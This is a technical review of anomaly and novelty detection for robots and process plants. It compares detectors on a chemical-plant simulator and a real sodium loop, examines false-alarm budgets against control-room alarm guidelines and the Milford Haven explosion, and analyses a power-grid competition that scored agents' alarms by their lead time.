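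The strength of this defence depends on how much novelty raises the risk of failure. In a task where the robot places a can in a bin, moving the camera raised the failure rate from 2% to 16%. In the T-block task, changing the block raised it only from 60% to 71%, so the operator learned little from a novelty alarm, since most ordinary runs also failed.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore changes in the data unless the model's performance gets substantially worse. Their test tracks the model's average loss, which for a robot could be its failure rate, and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the loss exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance.

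An ordinary statistical test with a 5% error rate is unsuitable for this because repeating it after every run would eventually produce a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are series of ranges that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. An operator can therefore check the results after every run without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

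These tests need outcomes, so they can't warn of the first failure. By the CUSUM delay formula, detection takes about 50 runs if the failure rate rises from 23% to 47%, as in Toolhang, and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 runs. Nearly half of those 50 runs would fail. A novelty detector could have raised an alarm during the first run. Outcome tests are more useful for deciding whether a particular kind of novelty should trigger an alarm at all.

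Like CUSUM, the method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) detects larger increases in loss sooner, on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the average loss since deployment began, which can react slowly to a late change. If a robot has completed 1,000 runs with a 23% failure rate before the rate jumps to 47%, its overall failure rate takes another 263 runs to reach 28%. CUSUM avoids this delay because its total never falls below zero.

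## A process simulator and a real plant at a fixed alarm budget

An engineer who chooses a plant's detector from simulator results assumes that its detection rate, or at least its rank among the alternatives, will be similar in the plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested both assumptions by running 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The detectors' ranking partly carried over from the simulator to the loop, but their detection rates did not.

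The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and which has been the standard test for fault detectors in chemical plants ever since. It models a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a stripper and a compressor. It has 53 channels of readings and commands, compared with 143 in the sodium loop.

### The same disturbances on both processes

Blakely created disturbances by editing recordings of normal operation, for example by adding a constant offset, an oscillation or extra noise to certain channels. Blakely used seven kinds of disturbance for both processes and two more only for the plant, because the simulator lacks the equipment they affect. Earlier comparisons of simulators with plants had used different faults on each, so nobody could tell whether the faults or the data caused the difference in results.

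The size of each disturbance depends on the range of the channel it affects, so the same disturbance works for a temperature and for a flow. The disturbances have four levels of severity, and the main results are for the second. At that level, the altered values follow a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of one-sixth of the channel's permitted range. For one simulator channel, that is more than three times the spread of its normal readings. The altered values still always stay within the permitted range, so an ordinary limit alarm, which reacts only to values outside it, cannot detect them. On the plant, a limit alarm raised no false alarms, but its median detection rate was zero at the first three levels and 11% at the fourth.

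The 11 detectors belong to four families:

- **Classical:** Hotelling's T² measures a scaled distance from the average reading, as MDS does, and PCA reconstruction measures what a projection leaves out, as DFM does. The other two are an isolation forest and a change-point detector, which measures how fast the signals change.
- **Neural:** An autoencoder compresses the readings and tries to rebuild them, and an LSTM tries to predict the next ones. Large errors give high scores.
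- **Dependency:** A Bayesian network models how each channel depends on a few others, and a second detector checks whether pairs of channels keep their usual relationship.
- **Causal:** Three detectors, called DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS and PCMCI+, estimate which channels influence which others and look for readings that don't fit.

Blakely trained each detector on undisturbed data from the process it would monitor and used the same settings on both.

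### Reading a detection rate at a budget

Both processes supply one sample every 30 seconds, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day. Blakely chose this budget before seeing any results and reported the share of disturbed samples each detector flagged at that rate. A budget of 1% would allow about 29 false alarms a day. Each site decides how many its control room can accept.

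The budget limits the fraction of scores that are false alarms, not their number. The LSTM produces about one score for every 20 from a sample-by-sample detector, so at 0.1% it would raise a false alarm only about once a week.

A detector can't always operate at a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%, because the rate jumps each time the threshold passes the score of another normal sample. The ROC curve is therefore a staircase, and every threshold corresponds to one of its corners. Plotting software joins the corners with straight lines. Suppose 2% of normal samples and 60% of disturbed samples share a detector's highest score. A threshold above that score flags nothing, and one just below it flags all of those samples. The line between these two points gives a detection rate of 3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but no threshold achieves this. Blakely therefore used the last corner within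 the budget, which in this example gives a detection rate of zero.

PCMCI+ produced only about 11 distinct scores for some 11,500 normal samples. On average, about a thousand of these samples shared each score, while the budget allowed only 11 false flags. Blakely left PCMCI+ out of the results at fixed budgets but kept it in the AUROC comparison, which can handle ties.

### Detection by family

The table gives the detection rate of the best detector in each family, first on the simulator and then on the plant, at the second severity level and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last row is the average of the rows above.

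| Effect on the signals | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow readings | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Small, occasional setpoint changes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Constant offset on linked channels | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
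| Added noise and lost precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| Average | 0.86 → 0.72 | 0.49 → 0.04 | 0.69 → 0.15 | 0.83 → 0.29 |

The neural detectors caught almost nothing on the plant. They also did poorly on the two disturbances tested only there, catching 12% of samples when several temperature readings shifted together and 10% when sensors got stuck at a fixed value. The best classical detector caught every sample from both disturbances.

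Every detector family completely missed the replayed readings on both processes. Blakely doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that the readings were recorded in normal operation, so each one looks normal. The detectors had also trained on them. To catch a replay, a detector would have to detect the join between old and new readings, or a mismatch with channels that still show live values.

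The neural results also show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few anomalous samples within a strict budget. On the frozen sensors, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.965, well above the 0.9 that Hendrycks and Gimpel called excellent. At the second severity level, neither neural detector caught more than 10% of the samples within the budget. NTS-NOTEARS had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.93 on the same disturbance, depending on severity, and its family caught none.

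Some of the differences between families may come from the way the test worked:

- The classical family has four members and the others have two each without PCMCI+, so it had more chances to produce a good result. An operator wouldn't know in advance which member to use, and running all four could produce up to 12 false alarms a day.
- The LSTM produces so few scores that it would have only about 575 for normal operation. One false flag among 575 already exceeds 0.1%, so its threshold had to lie above every normal score.
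- To save computation, the causal detectors and the Bayesian network received at most 30 channels. That is more than half of the simulator's channels but only about a fifth of the plant's, and a detector can't react to a channel it doesn't receive.
- Several neural and causal results changed noticeably when Blakely repeated the training with different random seeds. Across seeds, the AUROC of NTS-NOTEARS on the plant had an average standard deviation of 0.071.

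These could explain part of the drop on the plant, but not all of it. PCA reconstruction and the autoencoder both received every channel.

### Why a constant offset scores exactly chance

The change-point detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 on four of the plant's disturbances, but on the constant offset it got 0.500. Its score combines the change from one reading to the next, the change in that change, and the variance over a short window. If a fault adds the same amount $c$ to every reading $x_t$, the first of these is

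$$(x_t + c) - (x_{t-1} + c) = x_t - x_{t-1},$$

so the offset cancels out. It also cancels in the other two. The disturbed samples therefore have the same scores as the matching undisturbed ones, which makes AUROC 0.5 however large the offset. Blakely found 0.500 at all four severity levels on the plant and within 0.001 of that at the first three on the simulator. At the fourth it was 0.445, which neither this argument nor Blakely explains.

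The same detector did worse than guessing on frozen sensors, with an AUROC of 0.440 to 0.447. A healthy sensor always has some noise, so a frozen one varies less than normal and gets a low score. PCA reconstruction, which compares the readings themselves with their normal pattern, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the frozen sensors. An operator combining a few detectors that need little compute should therefore pick ones that measure different things, and an average detection rate doesn't show which ones do.

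When a real offset begins, the readings jump. The change-point detector could raise an alarm at that moment, the earliest warning possible. But if the offset lasted an hour and the detector flagged only that one sample out of 120, its detection rate would be 0.8%, and the alarm would hardly change its AUROC.

### How much of the ranking carries over

Blakely ranked the detectors on each process by their median result over the seven shared disturbances, using all four severity levels, and then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

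| Measure used for the ranking | Spearman correlation, simulator and plant |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.745 |
| Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | 0.650 |
| Detection rate at 0.5%, 1% or 2% false positives | 0.614 |
| Detection rate at 5% false positives | 0.340 |

A detector that does relatively well on the simulator therefore tends to do relatively well on the plant too. The collapse in detection rates doesn't contradict this, because the ranking stays the same if every detector gets worse by a similar amount.

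AUROC gave the highest correlation, but with so few detectors the differences between the rows may be due to chance. The table also doesn't show whether AUROC identifies the best detector for a strict budget, because each row compares two processes under one metric. An engineer choosing by AUROC would need to know how well it agrees with performance at that budget on the same process.

Detector rankings changed less between the simulator and the real plant than between disturbances. Blakely measured this with Kendall's correlation, which is based on the share of detector pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings. For the same disturbance on the two processes, the median correlation was 0.598. For two different disturbances on the same process, it was 0.422 on the plant and 0.484 on the simulator. Without ties, these values would mean that about 80% of pairs kept their order when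 the process changed, compared with 71% to 74% when the disturbance changed. An engineer may therefore learn more from testing a detector in a simulator on the kinds of fault it needs to detect than from testing it in a real plant on other kinds.

The evidence for any carry-over is fairly weak. Blakely shuffled the detectors' names to check whether it could be due to chance, and about one in 41 shuffles gave an average correlation over the five budgets as high as the real one. But the corresponding probability rose to 0.16 with only the second severity level, and to 0.15 with all disturbances and levels pooled instead of summarized by medians. The correlation stayed positive in each analysis, and Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

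### The earlier benchmark on distillation plants

*Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (Hartung, Franks and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 neural methods on the simulator and scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. All 27 scored above 0.90, but an untrained network scored 0.9333, higher than several trained ones. Seven other methods also scored 0.9333. A detector that flags every sample would get the same score if 87.5% of the samples were abnormal, so these eight may have done little more than flag every sample.

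The methods ranked very differently on a real plant. In *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data of a Continuous Distillation*, Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024) ran 22 of them on a small distillation column filled with water. The best method on the column had ranked 21st on the simulator, and the simulator's best method came tenth on the column. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.16.

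Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, extended the comparison to 30 methods, four of them classical, and to two industrial mixtures as well as water. One mixture contained butanol and the other contained OME, a family of ethers. The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant data, where no method exceeded 0.718. *Supporting Information for: Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) lists every method's rank, which gives these correlations with the simulator:

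| Plant data | Spearman correlation by F1 | Spearman correlation by AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Butanol and water | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| OME | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Water | 0.08 | −0.63 |

One forecasting network, LSTM-2S2-P, ranked 28th of 30 by F1 on the simulator, first on both butanol and water, and 28th on OME. Rankings also depended on the metric, with GenAD ranking 29th on OME by F1 but first by AUPR. Some of these differences in rank mean little because many methods had almost the same score. On water, the F1 scores of the 8th and 26th methods differed by only 0.024.

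Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the lower scores on real data. Real faults develop gradually, while the simulator introduces them as sudden steps. Controllers hide a fault by compensating for it, as in the earlier example of the leaking tank. The real sensors also have 5 to 20 times as much noise as the simulated ones.

A fourth possible reason is that both metrics depend on the share of abnormal samples. In the butanol test data 41% of samples were abnormal, so a detector that flagged everything would have an ordinary F1 of 0.58, above the average method's 0.538. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of abnormal samples, which averages 0.34 over the three plant datasets, and the methods averaged 0.361. These comparisons are only approximate, because the benchmark uses versions of both metrics that measure overlap between stretches of time. A detection rate at a fixed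 false-positive rate doesn't depend on the share of abnormal samples, so a change in that share can't explain the drop in Blakely's results.

Rankings carried over better in Blakely's study than in earlier work. Blakely suggests that the earlier rankings changed because the faults changed, whereas the sodium loop and the simulator had the same disturbances. In support of this, rankings change more between disturbances than between plants. The choice of detectors may also have contributed. Most of Hartung's methods were neural networks with similar scores, so their order could easily change, while Blakely's detector families differed far more in how much they detected.

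The studies also disagree about which kind of detector is better on a real plant. Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep networks beat classical methods. On OME, for example, the best F1 scores were 0.718 and 0.666, respectively. But they compare the best of 26 networks with the best of four classical methods. Blakely finds the reverse, comparing the best of four classical detectors with the best of two networks, so the larger group won in both studies. Classical methods also came first in the Hartung benchmark by average AUPR over the three plant datasets. Hartung and colleagues gave each method up to 24 hours of tuning, while Blakely never adjusted the initial neural settings.

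Neither study can show how much of the drop is due to simulation itself, because the simulated and real processes are different in both Blakely's work and the Hartung benchmark. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025), in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods*, argue that simulator data are better behaved because they come from a physical model with some added noise. In preliminary tests on data from their own laboratory plant, methods that had done excellently on the Tennessee Eastman process gave very poor results. A fair test would need both simulated and real data from one plant. Werner, Arweiler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset*, have now simulated 115 of that laboratory's experiments, including 36 with faults, but have not yet run any detectors on them.

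### From flagged samples to a warning

Blakely's figure of three false alarms a day may be too low. The test windows lie inside the training period, so the false-positive rates were measured on data the detectors had already learned. Errors are usually larger on new data, especially for a neural network that fits its training data closely, so a threshold that gives three false alarms a day on training data may give more on new data. The number of samples also limits the precision. By the formula from Novello and colleagues, a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate on 11,500 independent normal samples has a true rate between about 0.05% and 0.16% with 95% probability, or one to five false alarms a day. Successive plant readings aren't independent, so the real range is wider.

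The plant also ran unusually steadily. A program that divided the plant's record into segments labelled 96% of them as steady operation and found no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better, and perhaps to outperform the classical ones, on a plant that often changes its operating state.

The detection rates are per sample, so a low rate doesn't always mean the operator would miss the disturbance. The neural family's 10% on slow drift is equivalent to 12 flagged samples in an hour, and the first could come immediately or after 54 minutes. The detector might also have flagged every sample in one disturbed hour out of ten and none in the other nine. A rate of 1.00 is easier to interpret because it leaves almost no room for delay.

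Nothing fails in these recordings, so the study has no lead times. Blakely added the disturbances to finished recordings, so no controller responds to them. The recordings therefore lack one sign of trouble, the controller's response, but the original deviation is also larger than a working controller would allow. Blakely could have run the simulator with its controllers active but did not.

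## Control rooms: how many false alarms operators can absorb

The sodium loop's budget of three false alarms a day is far below the limit in industry guidelines, which allow up to 144 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, for one operator in steady operation. But under the same guidelines, every alarm should be worth acting on. In a plant with one real event a month, a detector that raises three false alarms a day gives about 90 false alarms for each real one. An operator might stop checking them even with enough time to check them all.

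### The Milford Haven explosion

Much of the guidance followed an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm that morning had disrupted the refinery and started a fire in one unit, but the catalytic cracker, another unit, kept running. Liquid was flowing into one of the cracker's vessels, and the control system showed the vessel's outlet valve as open when it was shut. The liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system, overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, and 26 people suffered minor injuries. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997.

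Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the investigation report. HSE's advice, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, is that plants should limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, make safety-critical ones easy to distinguish, and not let ultimate safety depend on an operator's response.

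Most of the 275 alarms were probably correct, in that a reading had crossed its limit. A false-alarm budget would not have prevented them, because engineers set it using data from normal operation. Novelty detectors could cause the same problem. During an upset, much of a plant looks unlike the training data, so dozens of detectors could correctly raise alarms within minutes.

### The guideline figures

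The best-known guideline comes from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), which first published it in 1999. EEMUA's *Publication 191* (2024) is the fourth edition. The International Society of Automation's standard, ISA-18.2, has similar figures, and the international standard IEC 62682 grew out of ISA-18.2 and uses the same kinds of measure. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* gives the original EEMUA figures and the ISA ones:

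| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation, EEMUA | Under 1 (144 a day) | The goal |
| | 2 (288 a day) | Manageable |
| | 5 (720 a day) | Probably too demanding |
| First ten minutes of an upset, EEMUA | Under 10 | Manageable |
| | Over 20 | Hard to cope with |
| Steady operation, ISA-18.2 | 1 to 2 | Target |
| Any ten-minute period, ISA-18.2 | Under 10 | Target |

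An alarm flood is a period with more alarms than the operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on both guidelines, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, with the flood ending when the rate drops below five. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from the control system maker Emerson, lists a typical target of less than 1% of the time in flood and calls for action above 5%.

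These limits apply to each operator, who may be responsible for hundreds of signals. If a console had 48 detectors and each raised three false alarms a day, the false alarms alone would reach the daily limit of 144.

Many control rooms exceed EEMUA's alarm limits. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) compared 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants with those limits. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one to two. Only two consoles came close to meeting the limit for upsets.

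### Where the figures come from

Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE and described the survey in *Alarming performance* (1998). EEMUA published its figures a year later. A survey can establish how many alarms operators receive, but it takes an experiment to find out how many they can handle. Plants had generally accepted EEMUA's figures by the time the Center for Operator Performance, an industry consortium, commissioned Louisiana State University to test them.

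In the first experiment, described in Uhack's *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline at one, two, five, ten or twenty alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing reports no difference in response time up to ten alarms, but significantly slower responses at twenty. The volunteers slowed down less when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them by time. A 2015 journal article on the experiment, with the same title, recommends a limit of one alarm a minute, ten times EEMUA's goal for steady operation.

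The volunteers were students, and each run lasted only ten minutes. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) therefore tested 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour runs, at 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Response times differed significantly between the rates of 25 and 30 alarms. According to Chemical Processing, the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where low-priority alarms began to pile up.

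If those are handling times, alarms pile up because they arrive faster than operators can deal with them. Thirty alarms in ten minutes, at 26 seconds each, would take one operator 13 minutes. The alarms in the last 11 minutes at Milford Haven amounted to about two hours of work for one person, or one hour for each of the two operators. The recommended rate of one alarm a minute seems reasonable for a busy spell but not for a whole shift, since alarms at 19 seconds each would take up nearly a third of the operator's time.

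The operators in the experiment had nothing to do except handle alarms, so the results are an upper limit. An article in Chemical Processing by two people involved in the research concludes that EEMUA's and ISA's figures are conservative. Both experiments varied the number of alarms and their display but not the share that were false, so this conclusion is about workload and doesn't show how many false alarms an operator will tolerate.

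### One real alarm in 91

Suppose a plant has $r$ real events in a given period, a detector catches a share $d$ of them, and it raises $f$ false alarms in the same period. If each detected event produces one alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,r}{d\,r + f}.$$

With one event in 30 days, perfect detection, and three false alarms a day, the fraction of alarms that are real is 1/(1 + 90), or one in 91. If the detector caught only 80% of events, about one alarm in 114 would be real. Reducing false alarms therefore raises this fraction far more than improving detection does. If events came once a year, even with perfect detection, only one alarm in 1,096 would be real.

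For half the alarms to be real, a detector that catches every event can raise only one false alarm a month. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 86,400 decisions in 30 days, so its false-positive rate can be at most about 0.001%, roughly a hundredth of the sodium loop's 0.1%. This assumes every false flag is a separate alarm. If false flags come in runs of seven, as in the earlier boiler example, the rate can be seven times as high.

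Such a strict threshold can greatly delay detection. Detector A from the first section catches 22% of novel samples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only about 3% when the threshold is set to allow one false flag a month. If samples are independent, the average wait for the first flag grows from about two minutes to 17, and about one in six half-hour faults passes with no alarm. By the earlier delay formula, CUSUM would cut the wait to about two minutes at the same false-alarm rate, although its advantage would be smaller on a real plant's correlated signals.

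Checking that a detector meets this standard is also slow. Even with independent samples, an engineer would need 90 days of normal operation without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most one a month. The 11,500 normal samples in the sodium-loop test cover four days.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, attributed many ignored alarms to designers who balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the event is. But requiring half of all alarms to be real is arbitrary. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, 90 false ones a month take 15 hours, which is worthwhile if the one real alarm prevents an explosion. This holds only if the operator checks the real alarm as carefully as the first false one.

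### Whether people keep responding

Laboratory studies give reason to doubt that. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, interrupted students at a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, and the rest tended to respond to all of them or none. An operator who did the same in a plant where one alarm in 91 is real would ignore the real one 99% of the time. However, one in 91 is far below the shares the experiment tested, and the students had less at stake than a plant operator would.

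False alarms may also do more damage than missed events. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (attending to other work while it is silent). In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. They had 32 students track a moving target and monitor a system with the help of an automatic aid. An aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. It also reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance.

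In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. This often-cited limit doesn't transfer easily to rare faults. The detector with one real alarm in 91 is well above it, because 99.9% of its decisions are right.

Evidence from working professionals is more reassuring. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied alerts that controllers received at work about aircraft on course to pass too close. About 45% of the alerts were false, so more than half were still real. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored real conflicts or reacted to them more slowly. They had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. Controllers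 can see the aircraft on radar and judge the conflict for themselves, which is much harder with a novelty score computed from 143 channels.

Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, also found that the share of relevant alarms made no difference. Alarms appeared every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. Only the speed affected how many targets people detected. However, even the slowest speed amounts to 75 alarms per ten minutes, and people knew which alarms to look for, whereas a false alarm from a novelty detector looks the same as a real one until somebody investigates it.

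One accident suggests that operators can stop responding even at ordinary alarm rates. Explosions at an Australian gas plant in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing on human performance in oil and gas, investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. The plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes, only slightly above the rate EEMUA calls manageable. One incident produced 8,500 alarms. The briefing doesn't give the share that were false, but the normal daily workload can hardly explain why operators ignored alarms.

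Operators don't always respond correctly, even to a credible alarm. HSE's *Control systems* assumes that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred. At the typical rate, a detector that catches 90% of events would lead to the correct action in about 81% of them. A high false-alarm rate would presumably lower that figure further.

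### Counting episodes, time in alarm, or work

Counting alarm episodes reflects an operator's workload better than counting flagged samples, but a detector can also have few episodes because its alarm almost never stops.

This happened in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, where Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) tested detection of cyberattacks on a laboratory control system that ran a simulated chemical reactor. Isolation forests scored four kinds of data: activity on the supervisory computer, activity on the controllers, network traffic, and the physical process. The team set the alarm threshold so that 1.4% of the one-minute windows in an attack-free recording exceeded it, or about 20 windows a day. They then applied the threshold to a second recording with 32 labelled attack actions in four campaigns.

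The detector that added up all four scores was in alarm for 93% to 95% of the windows outside the labelled actions. Its results on the last three campaigns depended greatly on how the researchers counted a detection:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack actions that overlap any alarm | 96.3% |
| Attack actions matched one-to-one with an alarm | 12.3% |
| Average number of alarm episodes | 1.3 |
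| Longest alarm | 3.8 hours |

One-to-one matching credits each alarm with detecting at most one attack action. If a single alarm lasts through a campaign of nine actions, the first measure counts nine detections and one-to-one matching counts one. Judged only by the number of alarm episodes, the detector would look excellent, since 1.3 alarms in a campaign of four to five hours is far below EEMUA's limit.

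Ozbek and colleagues do not count all time in alarm as false, because an attack can have effects between its labelled actions. They also describe one-to-one matching as deliberately strict. An operator who responds to a correct alarm at the start of a campaign doesn't need eight more. But if the alarm is almost always on, an alarm during an attack gives the operator no information, so the team reports one-to-one detection alongside time in alarm.

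AUROC was misleading here. Adding the physical data to the other three scores raised AUROC on the attack recording at every window length, yet the combined detector was the one almost constantly in alarm. AUROC also depended on the choice of normal data. For the combination of the three computer and network scores, it was up to 0.54 higher when the normal windows came from the separate attack-free recording than when they came from the attack recording. Those three scores separated the two recordings even before the first attack, with an AUROC of at least 0.944. The recordings apparently differed for reasons unrelated to the labelled attacks, perhaps a different operating state, which would also explain why a threshold set on one failed on the other.

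Time in alarm has a weakness of its own, because a brief alarm can take a long time to investigate. Three hypothetical detectors, each observed on a day without faults, show how the measures can disagree:

| Detector | Episodes | Time in alarm | Investigation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: twelve one-minute alarms, two minutes each to check | 12 | 0.8% | 24 minutes |
| Y: two ten-minute alarms, 45 minutes each to check | 2 | 1.4% | 90 minutes |
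| Z: one alarm all day, checked once for 30 minutes | 1 | 100% | 30 minutes |

Z has the fewest episodes but is useless after its first half hour, because a new fault can't trigger an alarm that is already on. Y has few episodes and little time in alarm, but it creates the most work. Investigation time is the closest measure of the burden on an operator, but it depends on the staff and their tools as well as the detector, and it can't be measured in benchmarks made from recordings, which involve no operator. A benchmark can at least report episodes and time in alarm together. A power-grid competition instead gave its alarms an attention budget.

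Plants may be able to measure how long operators spend on each false alarm from records they already keep, such as logs of operator actions. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which tested four ways of supporting operators on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant, used such logs and process data to predict whether operators would respond correctly to an alarm. Some of the measures had predictive value.

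Novelty alarms are likely to take longer to investigate than ordinary ones. An operator can tell from a high-level alarm which tank is affected and what remedy to try, but can tell from a novelty score only that the readings look unusual. HSE expects every alarm to have a defined response and to leave the operator enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. A novelty alarm without instructions has no defined response, and it may not leave enough time either. If it comes 20 minutes before a failure and the operator needs 15 minutes to find the cause, only five minutes are left to act.

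## A power-grid competition that scored alarms by their timing

In 2021 RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, held a competition that scored alarms by how long before a failure they came. The entrants were programs, called agents, that controlled a simulated power grid and could warn a human operator that they were about to lose control of it. Each agent was allowed only a few alarms. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and analyses the two leading agents.

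The simulator recorded when each blackout happened, so the organisers could score lead time directly. But they did not calculate AUROC, and the alarms did not have to come from a novelty detector. The two leaders mostly raised alarms about overloaded lines.

### Running a grid for a week

The simulated grid was about a third of a standard test network. Each of the 24 test scenarios covered one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. An agent could reroute power cheaply by changing connections at a substation, or pay to change how much the power stations produced.

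If a line stays overloaded for about 15 minutes, it disconnects automatically. Its power then flows through other lines, which may overload in turn. A scenario ends in a blackout as soon as the grid fails to meet demand at any substation.

A second program, the opponent, attacked the grid by disconnecting one of ten lines for two to eight hours. It did this about once a day, at random times, and more often chose heavily loaded lines. All entrants faced attacks at the same times but not always on the same lines.

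An agent in difficulty could send an alarm identifying which of three regions was in danger. No operator responded, so the agent stayed in control. This is unrealistic, but the organisers could measure lead time only if nobody intervened.

### The attention budget

The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget $\alpha$, which changes at each step $t$:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent sends an alarm,} \\ \min(3,\; \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

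There are 288 steps in a day, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. An agent can send an alarm only if it has at least 1 left. An agent with a full budget can therefore send three alarms in a row, but then has to wait 16 hours to send another. In the long run it can average 1.5 alarms a day, about a hundredth of the 144 that control-room guidelines allow.

An attention budget differs from a false-alarm budget because correct alarms use it up too. It would therefore limit the number of alarms even in an upset like the one at Milford Haven. But it does so by blocking any alarm that would exceed the remaining budget, even a useful one.

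### Points for an alarm

An agent that got through the week without a blackout received 100 points, regardless of how many alarms it had sent. An agent that had a blackout without sending a valid alarm received −200 points. An alarm was valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. The organisers considered ten minutes too short for an operator to study the problem, and an alarm more than an hour ahead not specific enough. If an agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted.

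For a valid alarm with a lead time of $L$ minutes, the paper gives a linear formula:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \frac{|L - 35|}{25}\right) \times F,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. But the scores in the paper's own results don't fit this formula. They fit a quadratic one:

$$\text{score} = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{L - 35}{25}\right)^2\right) \times F.$$

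Suppose an agent sends an alarm 40 minutes before a blackout and names the wrong region. The linear formula gives 100 × (1 − 5/25) × 2/3 = 53 points, and the quadratic one gives 100 × (1 − (5/25)²) × 2/3 = 64. The paper lists two alarms with this lead time, and both scored 64. The two leaders sent nine valid alarms in all:

| Lead time | Linear, right / wrong region | Quadratic, right / wrong region | Published scores |
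|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20 / 13.3 | 36 / 24 | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 40 / 26.7 | 64 / 42.7 | 42.7 and 42.7 |
| 35 minutes | 100 / 66.7 | 100 / 66.7 | 66.7 and 100 |
| 40 minutes | 80 / 53.3 | 96 / 64 | 64 and 64 |
| 45 minutes | 60 / 40 | 84 / 56 | 56 and 56 |

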